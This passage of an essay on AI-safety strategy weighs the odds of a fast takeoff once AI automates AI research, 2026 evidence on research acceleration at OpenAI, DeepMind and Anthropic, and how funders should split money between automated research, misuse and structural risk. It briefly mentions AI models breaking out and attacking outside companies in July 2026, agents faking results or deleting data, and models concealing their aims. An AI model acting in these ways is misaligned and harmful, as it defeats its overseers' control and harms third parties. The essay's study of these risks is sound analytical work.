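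A planner in early 2025 should not have adopted that range unchanged, because it came from two people who had chosen to study the subject, and other experts expected progress to level off. Averaging the middle of Eth and Davidson's range, 45 per cent, with a sceptic's 10 per cent gives a little over one in four. Allowing for new chips raises this to about one in three. Any estimate between 15 and 50 per cent was reasonable on the evidence.

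That is the probability of an explosion *if* AI automates research completely. For planning, it is close enough to the probability of a fast takeoff. A fizzle could also take AI far past human researchers within a year, which would raise the figure, and slow retraining could stretch an explosion over nearly two years, which would lower it. A planner who wants the chance of a fast takeoff by a particular date also has to multiply by the chance of full automation by then. As Toby Ord has stressed, estimates of when full automation would happen varied widely.

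A one-in-three chance is high enough to justify serious preparation for something that could be catastrophic. Even the workshop participants who thought an explosion unlikely mostly accepted that it was possible and deserved preparation. But at those odds a slow takeoff was still more likely, so a plan that was useful only in a fast one would probably be useless.

People who made their plans in mid-2024 had less evidence. Epoch's estimates and Davidson's earlier work on takeoff were available, but Eth and Davidson's synthesis was not. A planner could have reached about the same figure with more uncertainty. Nothing available in 2024 supported near certainty in either direction.

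It was also unclear whether waiting for more evidence would help. Toner and colleagues found that each camp at the workshop could explain away evidence that seemed to favour the other. For example, models at the time struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Those who expected slow progress took this as a sign that the models lacked general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools and predicted rapid improvement once someone fixed them. Those who expected fast progress also pointed to the growing share of tasks that AI could do. The other camp replied that these were the easy tasks, and that getting through them quickly only meant reaching the hard ones sooner.

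### AI agents inside the companies

By late 2026 there was much more to measure. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had met its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence, for 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total running time had been lower than the staff's total working time.

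An hour of an agent's time isn't equivalent to an hour of a researcher's time, so these figures can't show that research output quadrupled. OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind such measures. It found that experiments per researcher had reached a record, but it also had much more computing power than in 2025. High-level planning was a tiny part of what the agents produced. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

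OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents finished their work without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the estimates. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share agents completed unaided rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time when monitoring training runs, but 25 per cent when writing the code that runs finished models for users.

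These figures are good evidence that automated research is getting closer. They are a less reliable measure of how much the models improved, because researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If researchers learned what agents are good at and stopped assigning the rest, success rates would rise even if the models had not improved. The gap between 79 and 25 per cent also fits the Amdahl's-law argument, since the tasks that agents fail at will take up more and more of people's time. Someone who expects an explosion can point out that success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, but neither the gap nor this increase is much evidence about *r*.

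A survey in the same report is more relevant to the limit on experiments. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents, and the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power, or 40 per cent of its staff. Researchers would not give up that much computing power if it were the only thing holding research back, so labour still seemed to matter a great deal in late 2026. However, the question was hypothetical, and OpenAI predicted in its September report that computing power might become more important as other bottlenecks eased.

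The amount of agent work has also grown quickly. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures the value of agent use by OpenAI's researchers at the prices outside customers pay. This is a measure of research input, so it can double without research output doubling, for example if a company switches to a more expensive model or lets agents try many approaches that fail.

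According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and people still guided or contributed to about 88 per cent of code changes. The capability measure is more direct evidence about takeoff than OpenAI's task figures, because it tracks the pace of progress. But a steady pace before full automation doesn't rule out acceleration afterwards.

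In November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, had described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the company's recent gains. This gives a different impression from the October report, but both could be right if the effect had only recently become large, or if AI's help had kept progress steady as ideas got harder to find. The October report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu's remark was a judgement in an interview.

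### The pace of progress

The most thorough outside investigation so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

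METR based the estimate partly on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Different analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all companies, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

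METR also estimated that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though it was very unsure of this. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the following year. This finding bears most directly on the speed of takeoff, but it is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

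Anthropic had been more cautious in public. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR read the private version of that statement and calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. That is almost 2, but the public wording had made the speed-up sound clearly smaller than it was.

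Another possible explanation for the faster progress is reasoning training, which teaches models to work through problems at length before answering. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a pseudonymous writer's running thread of comments, responds to METR by comparing the histories of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, but began improving about twice as fast in late 2025. If coding agents caused Anthropic's speedup, it is odd that OpenAI didn't speed up again. Perhaps Anthropic got the benefit of reasoning training a year later.

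METR partly agrees. It thinks causes other than AI probably had a large role in late 2025 and that AI became the main cause afterwards. Outsiders can't tell from the public scores which explanation is right. METR's view deserves more weight because it had access to far more evidence than nostalgebraist did, but outsiders can't check that evidence. A second clear increase in speed at either company would be hard to explain as the late arrival of reasoning training.

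Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has never seen, after the first and usually longest stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, used OpenAI's figures for 13 models, which the company tested on its own computer code. Until early 2026, the logarithm of the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. From February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the resources used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

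Loss is a better measure of progress than lines of code or agent hours, because it depends on the finished model. But a faster fall in loss doesn't show that AI caused the speedup. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that ordinary causes could explain most of the change. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president said a model from around March 2026 combined two years of research. The company could then have caught up quickly by applying that research and using computing power it already had.

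The timing supports gw. OpenAI said in September that its median researcher had made only modest use of agents at the start of the year. A model released in March must have been in development well before then, so agents can hardly have done most of the work on it. They may have contributed much more to the models that followed in the summer and autumn. The start of the change is therefore weak evidence for a feedback loop. The later part could be stronger evidence if the fast decline continues after the backlog of old ideas runs out.

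Other measures of capability did not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report, describes a hypothesis that METR published on 5 December to explain the difference. Under this hypothesis, models differ in how well they use long outputs, so better pretraining may not translate directly into better performance on tasks. For now, we can't treat a sevenfold change in loss as a sevenfold change in the pace of AI progress.

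Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised a related problem in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and pointed out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could make large gains at that stage without any change in its pretraining loss.

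Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the growth of AI capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with less computing power than outsiders supposed. A software explosion is possible only if better software can produce large gains. Kaplan's account makes it less likely that a fixed stock of chips would stop progress, as it would have if most past gains had come from larger training runs.

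But it doesn't settle the value of *r*, because *r* also depends on how much research went into the better algorithms. Anthropic may have used a modest amount of computing power to train each model and much more to run the experiments that showed how to train it. Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, as people who expect it to limit a takeoff would predict.

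### Which beliefs moved

The evidence from 2026 should have changed beliefs about when automated research will arrive more than beliefs about what will happen afterwards. OpenAI's agents can now do a large share of short research tasks without help. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. In early 2025, a planner could reasonably have expected full automation to take another ten years or more, but that view is much harder to defend now.

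The evidence on speed is weaker. A twofold acceleration fits the early part of an explosion, but it also fits the Amdahl's-law model with half the work automated. The loop Eth and Davidson describe requires AI to do all the work, and no company has reached that point. No one has measured *r* with AI doing the research and the number of chips held fixed. At OpenAI, agents, experiments and computing power all increased together, so we can't tell from its figures how much each contributed.

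There are still some reasons to raise the estimate. Eth and Davidson argue that if full automation comes sooner, software will probably be further from its limits at that point, and *r* is more likely to be above 1. METR's failure to find an obvious bottleneck and Kaplan's account of algorithmic progress are also reasons to raise it. A reasonable estimate of the probability of a fast takeoff, given full automation, has perhaps risen from about one in three to about two in five, though anything from 20 to 60 per cent is still defensible.

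The overall chance of a fast takeoff by a given date has risen more, because it depends on both the chance of automation by then and the chance that a fast takeoff follows. Suppose a planner in early 2025 gave a 30 per cent chance to full automation by 2030 and now gives it 60 per cent. The chance of automation by 2030 followed by a fast takeoff has then risen from 10 per cent to 24 per cent. It would have risen to 20 per cent if only the arrival estimate had changed, so most of the increase comes from expecting automation sooner.

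CSET's warning about new data has held up fairly well. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz took METR's findings to confirm that AI might be able to improve itself without human help within a year or so, and he changed his already pessimistic view only slightly. According to nostalgebraist, the same acceleration may have had little to do with automated research. Mowshowitz wrote that many other people did change their minds, but mainly to expect self-improving AI sooner.

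Nobody had these findings in 2024, but they help to assess whether the field concentrated on automated research because its members exaggerated how soon AI would speed up research. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who has worked on these risks for years, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If METR's estimate is right, they underestimated the speed-up.

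That helps defend the forecasts about arrival and the decision to start early on overseeing AI research. It helps much less to defend the money and time spent preparing for an explosion lasting months. Those preparations depended on a judgement about what happens after AI takes over the research, and the evidence for that judgement is only a little better than it was in early 2025.

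## Neglectedness and diminishing returns

The chance of a fast takeoff affects the total value of work on automated research. A donor deciding where to give the next dollar also needs to know how much other people are already doing. Within any problem, people tend to take the cheapest and most promising opportunities first, so each added dollar achieves less than the one before. A donor who wants to do the most good should therefore fund the problem where the next dollar achieves the most, until a dollar would achieve as much on another problem.

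*Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes how Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, applied this rule to global health. For example, it compares malaria in sub-Saharan Africa with childhood cancer in the United States. Malaria kills far more children and costs less to prevent, so a grantmaker would fund malaria prevention first and turn to cancer only when a dollar would save as many children there. Oehlsen adds that no philanthropic organisation has enough money to reach that point. AI safety is a much smaller field, where one large funder can within a year change how much good the next dollar does.

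### Logarithmic returns

Suppose spending *x* on a problem does good equal to *w*·ln(*x*), where ln is the natural logarithm and *w* is the problem's weight. The weight combines how much harm the problem could cause, how likely that harm is, and how well the problem responds to effort. Each doubling of spending then adds the same amount of good, about 0.69*w*, and the next unit of spending is worth *w*/*x*.

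Suppose one problem has a weight of 2 and $100 million in funding, and another has a weight of 10 and $1 billion. The next million dollars is worth 2/100, or 0.02, on the first problem and 10/1,000, or 0.01, on the second. It does twice as much good on the smaller problem, even though the larger one matters five times as much. This advantage lasts until the smaller problem has $200 million. After that, the larger problem should get five dollars for every dollar that goes to the smaller one, which keeps spending in proportion to weight.

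The logarithm comes from work on problems whose difficulty nobody knows, even to within a factor of ten. In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked how likely work on such a problem, for example building a cheap fusion reactor, is to succeed. He assumed that effort achieves nothing until it passes some threshold, and then solves the problem completely. If the threshold is equally likely to fall within any doubling between a lower limit *a* and an upper limit *b*, the chance of success by the time total effort reaches *z* is ln(*z*/*a*)/ln(*b*/*a*).

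With limits of $1 million and $1 billion, each doubling adds about ten percentage points to the chance of success. Going from $250 million to $500 million adds the same amount as going from $10 million to $20 million, but costs 25 times as much. Cotton-Barratt offered this as a rough approximation for the middle of the range when better information is missing.

Cotton-Barratt then extended the argument to whole fields of research. He supposed that a field contains many problems, that their difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude, and that the hard ones are no more valuable than the easy ones. If researchers start with the easy problems, each new batch of solutions is about as valuable as the last but takes several times more resources. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had derived a similar law in 1978 from the history of science, where first-rate discoveries came at a steady rate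 while resources grew exponentially. Cotton-Barratt found the same pattern in new drug approvals in the United States, though he thought other causes might also have slowed them.

### Where the three factors came from

The best-known method for applying the rule comes from GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose research project GiveWell Labs later became Open Philanthropy. GiveWell's 2012 post *Strategic cause selection* asks why businesses, governments or other donors would not solve a problem anyway. GiveWell (2013) was looking for causes that received unusually little philanthropic money relative to their importance and tractability (how readily effort produces progress).

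In *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* (2014), GiveWell cofounder Holden Karnofsky judged political causes by how much good a victory would do, how likely it was, and how many others were already pushing for it. He called the last criterion crowdedness, the opposite of neglectedness. He thought he could judge all three only roughly. For importance, he trusted himself to tell an enormous issue from a reasonably important one, but not to make much finer distinctions.

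Later in 2014, Cotton-Barratt turned the tests into quantities that multiply. EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an encyclopedia entry named after importance, tractability and neglectedness, defines them as follows:

| Factor | Definition |
|---|---|
| Importance | Good done per percentage point of the problem solved |
| Tractability | Percentage of the problem solved per percentage increase in resources |
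| Neglectedness | Percentage increase in resources per extra dollar or person |

The product of the three factors is the good done by an extra dollar or person. An extra million dollars increases funding by 1 per cent for a problem that has $100 million and by 0.1 per cent for one that has $1 billion. Neglectedness therefore corresponds to 1/*x*, and the product of the other two factors is *w*.

The multiplication holds by definition, but returns are logarithmic only if importance and tractability stay the same as spending grows, an assumption that *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) traces to a talk by Cotton-Barratt. The assumption fails in a field that has used up its good ideas or one that has just discovered a much better method.

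### The case for the focus in 2024

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, defined *x* as all the relevant resources that people will put into a risk before they need the solution, not just the money they have already spent. Suppose two risks have equal weight and each has received $50 million so far. If others will later add $150 million to one and $950 million to the other, the next dollar does five times as much good on the first. Cotton-Barratt used this to argue for more work on scenarios in which AI comes soon. The definition also means that neglectedness depends on a forecast of what other people will do.

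In 2024 that forecast seemed to favour automated research. Hardly anyone outside the safety community was preparing for it, and even inside the community few people specialised in AI control. Many other groups had their own reasons to counter misuse. Police and intelligence agencies pursue attackers, security firms earn money by stopping them, and public-health bodies prepare for epidemics whether or not anyone uses AI to cause them. A safety researcher who moved from misuse to automated research could therefore expect others to continue the work on misuse, but one who moved in the opposite direction could not expect the same for automated research.

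This reasoning is much stronger for computer attacks than for engineered pandemics. A bank that loses money to hackers will pay for better protection, but nobody sells a bank protection against a pandemic that may never come. In 2012, GiveWell pointed out that governments have some reason to avert catastrophes but no natural interest group lobbies them to prepare. Of the 82 foundations it examined, two worked on nuclear proliferation and one on biological threats. The survey was old by 2024 and did not cover government budgets, which are far larger than philanthropic ones. Still, it is a reason to doubt that biological misuse was already being adequately addressed. The field's main funder was also giving far less to biosecurity than to technical AI safety.

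The forecast for automated research may also have been too pessimistic. AI companies have their own reasons to oversee their research systems, since an agent that fakes results or deletes data wastes expensive computing time. A careful planner could have expected companies to pay for much of the everyday oversight. They had less reason to check whether a capable model was hiding its aims, or to plan what a government should do in an intelligence explosion, so that work was a better candidate for outside funding.

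### How takeoff speed changes who does the work

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued in 2022 that takeoff speed largely determines what people who worry about AI catastrophe should do. In a fast takeoff, the danger of AI seizing control never looks much more obvious than it does today. Most of the industry therefore has no reason to work on it until too late, and the people who already worry have to do most of the alignment research, much like an ordinary research field trying to solve a technical problem.

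In a slow takeoff, AI becomes a huge part of the economy before it can threaten everyone, and companies hire people to fix the alignment problems that show up in their products. These later researchers will far outnumber the people who worry about catastrophe now, but they may not be cautious enough or plan enough. Shlegeris described the work of the two groups as a collaboration across time. The early researchers should work out which parts of the problem companies will neglect and concentrate on those. To choose a project, they have to predict which problems will become obvious, to whom and when.

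The amount of work industry does can greatly change the value of an additional researcher. Suppose people who worry about catastrophe will put 1,000 researcher-years into alignment, and industry will add 200 in a fast takeoff or 9,000 in a slow one. For a problem of the same weight, one more researcher-year is worth 1/1,200 of that weight in the fast case and 1/10,000 in the slow case, so it is worth about eight times as much in the fast case. A researcher who expects a slow takeoff can recover much of the difference by finding an important problem that industry won't work on.

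Shlegeris had mostly come to expect a slow takeoff, and this changed his mind about some well-known alignment proposals. These included debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges, and iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), in which people use copies of an AI to answer harder questions than one copy could, then train a new model on the results. He came to think that companies would adopt simple versions of these ideas without prompting, because a company that needs to check a new model's answers will obviously use its existing models to help. He thought the proposals' inventors had worked out how far such methods could go, and he summed this up as "IDA is futurism, not a proposal," a slogan he admitted was slightly exaggerated.

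This counts against part of the 2024 plan, because using AI to supervise AI is central to automated alignment research and companies have strong reasons to develop it themselves. By Shlegeris's argument, an outside donor who expects a slow takeoff should pay for work on where these methods fail, and leave the simple versions to the companies. Companies are also more likely to neglect safety measures that are expensive or slow. They will probably accept one that makes training 1 per cent more expensive, and resist one that needs a hundred times the computing power and three more years of testing.

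### Hidden problems and calendar time

One commenter accepted that problems would show up early in a slow takeoff but denied that this would make the danger more obvious. Developers train models partly on human approval, so a model learns to avoid behaviour that people notice and dislike. This training doesn't remove problems that people can't see. Companies will keep working on a model until its faults stop being visible, and then sell it. The danger of a takeover could therefore look no greater at the end of a slow takeoff than at the beginning.

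Shlegeris replied that people do notice slight misalignment in products they use every day. He thought most machine-learning researchers would agree that Facebook's news feed was optimized for clicks in a way that users disliked, and that small catastrophes would probably make the larger danger more obvious. The commenter answered that companies fix the kind of fault that customers dislike. Someone whose feed shows only opinions they agree with may be content with it, though other people can still see the problem. In the commenter's view, the worst faults would be ones that nobody notices or traces to the algorithm, and fixing the visible faults might create more of these hidden ones.

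The breakout of OpenAI's models in July 2026 partly supports Shlegeris, because a serious failure came to light before AI was strong enough to threaten everyone. But that failure involved attacks on outside companies, which are hard to overlook, and the commenter's argument concerns failures that would leave no such trace. If the commenter is right, people who worry about catastrophe still have important work to do in a slow takeoff, above all finding out whether a well-behaved model is concealing something. Shlegeris's advice to look for what industry will miss leads to the same work.

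A second reply was that research needs calendar time as well as labour. Even if industry eventually supplies most of the researcher-years, some safety problems may take longer to solve than the takeoff lasts, and adding people doesn't always speed up the work. Knowing early which approaches to AI are safe would let developers favour them before investing heavily in others. Once a solution was found, every organisation with a supercomputer would still need time to accept and apply it. Plate tectonics took decades to win general acceptance among geologists, even though they had no commercial reason to resist it.

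This reply weakens the argument that future industry work makes present work unnecessary. A dollar in 2035 can't replace an experiment that had to begin in 2025, so a planner shouldn't count all future spending in *x* at full value. How much this matters depends on the length of the takeoff. If the takeoff lasts a century, people can leave much of the work until later, but ten years might be too short to solve a hard problem.

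The need for calendar time is also a problem for plans to have AI systems do a hundred years of safety research in less than one. AI can supply a great deal of labour in a year, but it can't make training runs instantaneous, or make governments and rival companies accept a new standard as fast as it can write one. These delays are therefore a better reason to start slow, basic research now than to save most of the work for automated researchers.

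Another commenter disputed that people who worry about catastrophe do most alignment research even today. Whether they do depends partly on what counts as alignment research. If it includes only work that would also apply to superhuman systems, or only work by people who fear catastrophe, then they do most of it almost by definition. The commenter has a good case under a broader definition, since most of the 2026 conference papers on AI safety had no link to a known safety organisation or funder. By then, at least part of the field already resembled what Shlegeris described for a slow takeoff.

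### When the argument reverses

Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety, security and recruitment grew about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. If the problem's weight had stayed the same, the next dollar in 2026 would do about a sixth as much good as in 2024. But the weight probably rose. Suppose a planner's estimate of the chance of full automation by 2030 followed by a fast takeoff rose from 10 to 24 per cent. Work useful only in that case would then have 2.4 times the weight, and the next dollar spent on it would do about 40 per cent as much good as in 2024.

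A fall of that size is no reason to leave the field if other fields have become crowded too, and biosecurity grants grew at least fivefold over the same period. The next dollar should go to misuse instead of automated research when the ratio of spending on automated research to spending on misuse exceeds the ratio of their weights. For example, if automated research has three times the weight of misuse, the next dollar should go to misuse once automated research has more than three times the money.

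The table shows the ratio of automated research's weight to misuse's weight at which the next dollar would do equal good on either. It uses projected biosecurity grants of $225 million in 2026 and a hypothetical figure of $500 million for useful outside spending on misuse.

| What counts as automated research | Biosecurity grants only | With $500 million from others |
|---|---|---|
| All of Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety money ($1 billion) | 4.4 | 1.4 |
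| Its three grants closest to the subject ($300 million) | 1.3 | 0.4 |

The top row is too high, since much of that money pays for other work. The bottom row leaves out smaller grants, other donors and the companies' own spending on oversight, though some of the $300 million is for later years. Someone who thinks automated research matters five times as much as misuse should keep funding it under every count, while someone who gives the two equal weight should switch to misuse unless the narrow count and the outside spending figure are both right. In 2024 supporters could say automated research was so neglected that its exact weight hardly mattered. That is no longer true, so they now have to defend the weight they give it.

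The reversal will come sooner for some kinds of work than for others. If Resolution hires as planned, it could roughly double the number of people working on automated alignment research, and so halve the value of adding another researcher. Unless that research has also become twice as important, it is probably where the early argument from neglectedness has weakened most.

A single large grant can also run into diminishing returns. If a field has $100 million, a grant of $160 million raises its spending to 2.6 times the original level. Under logarithmic returns, the last dollar of the grant does only 38 per cent as much good as the first, and the average dollar about 60 per cent as much. Coefficient Giving can't ignore this effect, although a donor with $10,000 can.

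Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) reports that the funder has come to put much more emphasis on the size of a problem over the past decade, though it has found that the first dollars in a truly neglected field can be especially effective. It is willing to fund a crowded field if the problem is large enough, and it reviews its programmes in case other funders have moved in. This approach is consistent with the formula, but the formula also implies that a problem with ten times the money needs ten times the weight to justify the next dollar. Coefficient Giving has not published a comparison of that kind for automated research and misuse.

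### When more effort brings rising returns

The formula fails if early spending makes later spending more productive. A new field may have no experienced supervisors, shared tests or agreed questions. The first researchers have to provide these, which lets later researchers achieve more. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, a problem can't be solved until a fixed amount of routine work is finished, so paying for only half of that work produces no solution.

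Even where returns diminish, they may do so more slowly than the formula implies. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number. The relationship was logarithmic in mature fields but closer to a square root in new ones. If value is *w*·√*x*, with *x* in millions of dollars, the next unit is worth *w*/(2√*x*). That is 0.1 for the problem of weight 2 with $100 million and about 0.16 for the problem of weight 10 with $1 billion. The next unit is therefore worth more on the larger problem, the opposite of the logarithmic result. Wagner-Döbler's measure is only a stand-in for progress, but the comparison shows that the shape of the curve can change which problem should get the next unit.

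In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that alignment research would reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI at a roughly steady rate of about one percentage point a year. This is compatible with diminishing returns, because he was measuring progress over time and expected the number of researchers to keep growing, so each added researcher could still achieve less. As Cotton-Barratt points out, if resources grow exponentially and returns are logarithmic, progress over time is a straight line.

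Rising returns would help justify concentration in 2024. With only a few dozen people in the field, it may have been better to build one research community that could train others than to spread them over several subjects. GiveWell argued in 2013 that a lack of ready projects doesn't show that a cause has no room for money, because funders sometimes have to commit for years before good projects appear. This defence applies to the early stages of a field. Once a field has organisations, tests and experienced staff, it has already made the gains that justified building it, and further growth needs a different reason.

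### Outside spending of the wrong kind

Karnofsky warned that a policy area may be crowded in some respects and empty in others, for example with plenty of academic research but little work at think tanks. To measure neglectedness, Open Philanthropy tried to count only relevant spending. Oehlsen admits that this is hard to define, but it roughly means money aimed at the same problem through channels the funder might also use. For lead poisoning in poorer countries, that came to about $10–15 million a year, excluding private investment and basic research on how lead harms the body.

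By the same test, less of the outside work on AI misuse counts. Filtering fraudulent emails may do little to stop an AI system that finds new flaws in hospital software, and stockpiling seasonal flu vaccine may be no use against an engineered virus. If others spend $1 billion on preventing misuse but only a tenth of it bears on the catastrophic cases, the relevant total is $100 million, and the next dollar is worth ten times as much as it first appeared. People who left misuse to governments and security firms in 2024 needed to estimate that fraction as well as the total.

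Likewise, only part of industry's alignment work should count as work on aligning automated researchers. A commenter on Shlegeris's argument imagined a company that fixes its self-driving car with a thousand small patches, such as a slight preference for looking at street signs, none of which would help align a different and more powerful system. Some of the methods that AI companies use to adjust their models' everyday behaviour will carry over to automated researchers, but counting all the staff who do this work would make the problem look less neglected than it is.

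### Structural risk

Structural risks may be more neglected than either automated research or misuse. A person who loses influence as power slowly shifts to a few companies may not know whom to blame, and can't buy a product that would prevent it. Oehlsen suggests looking for problems whose victims have too little weight in markets and elections. Future citizens under weakened institutions fit that description. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind acknowledged that AI companies are badly placed to work on these risks.

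It isn't clear how much relevant work others are already doing, and nobody has published an estimate. Economists study the effects of automation on wages, competition authorities investigate large companies, and political scientists have long studied how democracies fail. Perhaps little of this work concerns very capable AI, but some of it would still help.

The weight is even harder to estimate. A structural risk may be enormous, yet more money may do nothing to reduce it. Coefficient Giving now relies less on judgements of tractability than it did in its early years, because causes that look hopeless can become tractable within a few years. Its early support for campaigners who wanted more housing in American cities seemed unlikely to succeed, but the movement has since won major reforms. Oehlsen also warns that this way of comparing causes may overrate small, measurable improvements and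 miss chances for much larger change.

We therefore can't conclude from neglectedness alone that structural risk deserved more money than automated research. But people who moved to automated research in 2024 because nobody else was working on it were willing to back a problem with few workers, uncertain tractability and potentially huge harm. Structural risk had the same features, so a planner who relied on neglectedness should have funded at least enough work to find out whether money could reduce it.

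## Whether effort achieves more if automation comes soon

Someone who expects full automation of AI research to come late may still have reason to prepare for it coming early, because the preparation might do more good in that case. An effort's leverage in a scenario is how much it achieves if that scenario happens. To choose between scenarios, a planner multiplies leverage by probability. Suppose automation by 2030 has a 20 per cent chance, but preparing for it has five times the leverage of preparing for later automation. An hour spent on early automation is then worth 0.2 × 5 = 1, and an hour spent on later automation is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the hour is better spent on early automation even though it is less likely.

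*Timelines to what?*, a 2026 post on the blog of the funder Coefficient Giving, works through an example that starts with Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimate of how much of the important decision-making about AI will happen in each period. It then gives the years before 2029 three times the normal weight and the years after 2036 a third of the normal weight.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Multiplier | Share after adjustment |
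|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The post applies these figures to someone who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree and be 40 per cent more effective from 2029 to 2036. Without the multipliers, the student gives up 15 points of importance and gains 40 per cent of 45 points, or 18, so the degree is worth taking. With the multipliers, the student gives up 45 points to gain the same 18. Any multiplier above 1.2 on the early years would reverse the decision.

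The multipliers come from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and the post warns that they may be totally wrong. An error matters little to the student but a lot to a funder dividing a budget. For example, if the early multiplier were 1.2, the years before 2029 would get 24 per cent of the weight instead of 44 per cent.

### Reasons on each side

Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, lists the main reasons for thinking that leverage is higher in one case or the other. Four favour planning for early automation:

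- Fewer people will have had the chance to work on safety, so each one contributes more.
- We can predict more about how developers will build the AI, and about the balance of power between countries.
- If catastrophe is unlikely overall, much of the remaining danger probably lies in the cases where automation comes unusually soon.
- People can switch from early plans to late ones more easily than the other way round.

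Five favour planning for later automation:

- Many people in the field are junior and will have more influence in ten years.
- Some work, such as building a movement or negotiating certain treaties, needs many steps in sequence.
- The Trump administration may be unusually unlikely to listen to advocates of AI safety.
- If catastrophe is very likely overall, the cases where humanity survives are probably ones where it had more time.
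- The best futures may be easier to reach with more time to prepare, although authoritarian countries are also more likely to lead AI development by then.

Two of these reasons are the same argument applied to different beliefs about the danger. Effort usually changes the odds most when they are close to even. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe, *p*, rises with effort along an S-shaped (logistic) curve, a small extra effort raises *p* by an amount proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). An optimist might put *p* at 80 per cent if automation comes early and 95 per cent if it comes late. *p*(1 − *p*) is then 0.16 in the early case and 0.0475 in the late one, so effort achieves over three times as much in the early case. A pessimist who puts *p* at 5 per cent and 20 per cent gets the same two values in reverse order and should plan for late automation. The two can therefore disagree about which case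 to work on even though both think early automation is more dangerous.

The point about the Trump administration applies only until the presidential term ends in January 2029. It weakens the case for advocacy in Washington if automation comes before then, but has little bearing on whether effort would achieve more if automation came in 2030 rather than 2040.

Delaney finds the reasons for early planning a bit stronger and suggests acting on the 30th-percentile date, by which the planner thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that automation will have arrived. This is only moderately earlier than the median date. Delaney also thinks people should specialise, with staff at leading AI companies and in key government posts concentrating on very early automation and school students on later dates, even if they all agree on the probabilities.

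### Later automation and slower takeoff

In a January 2026 Forethought note, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill compare three worlds, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

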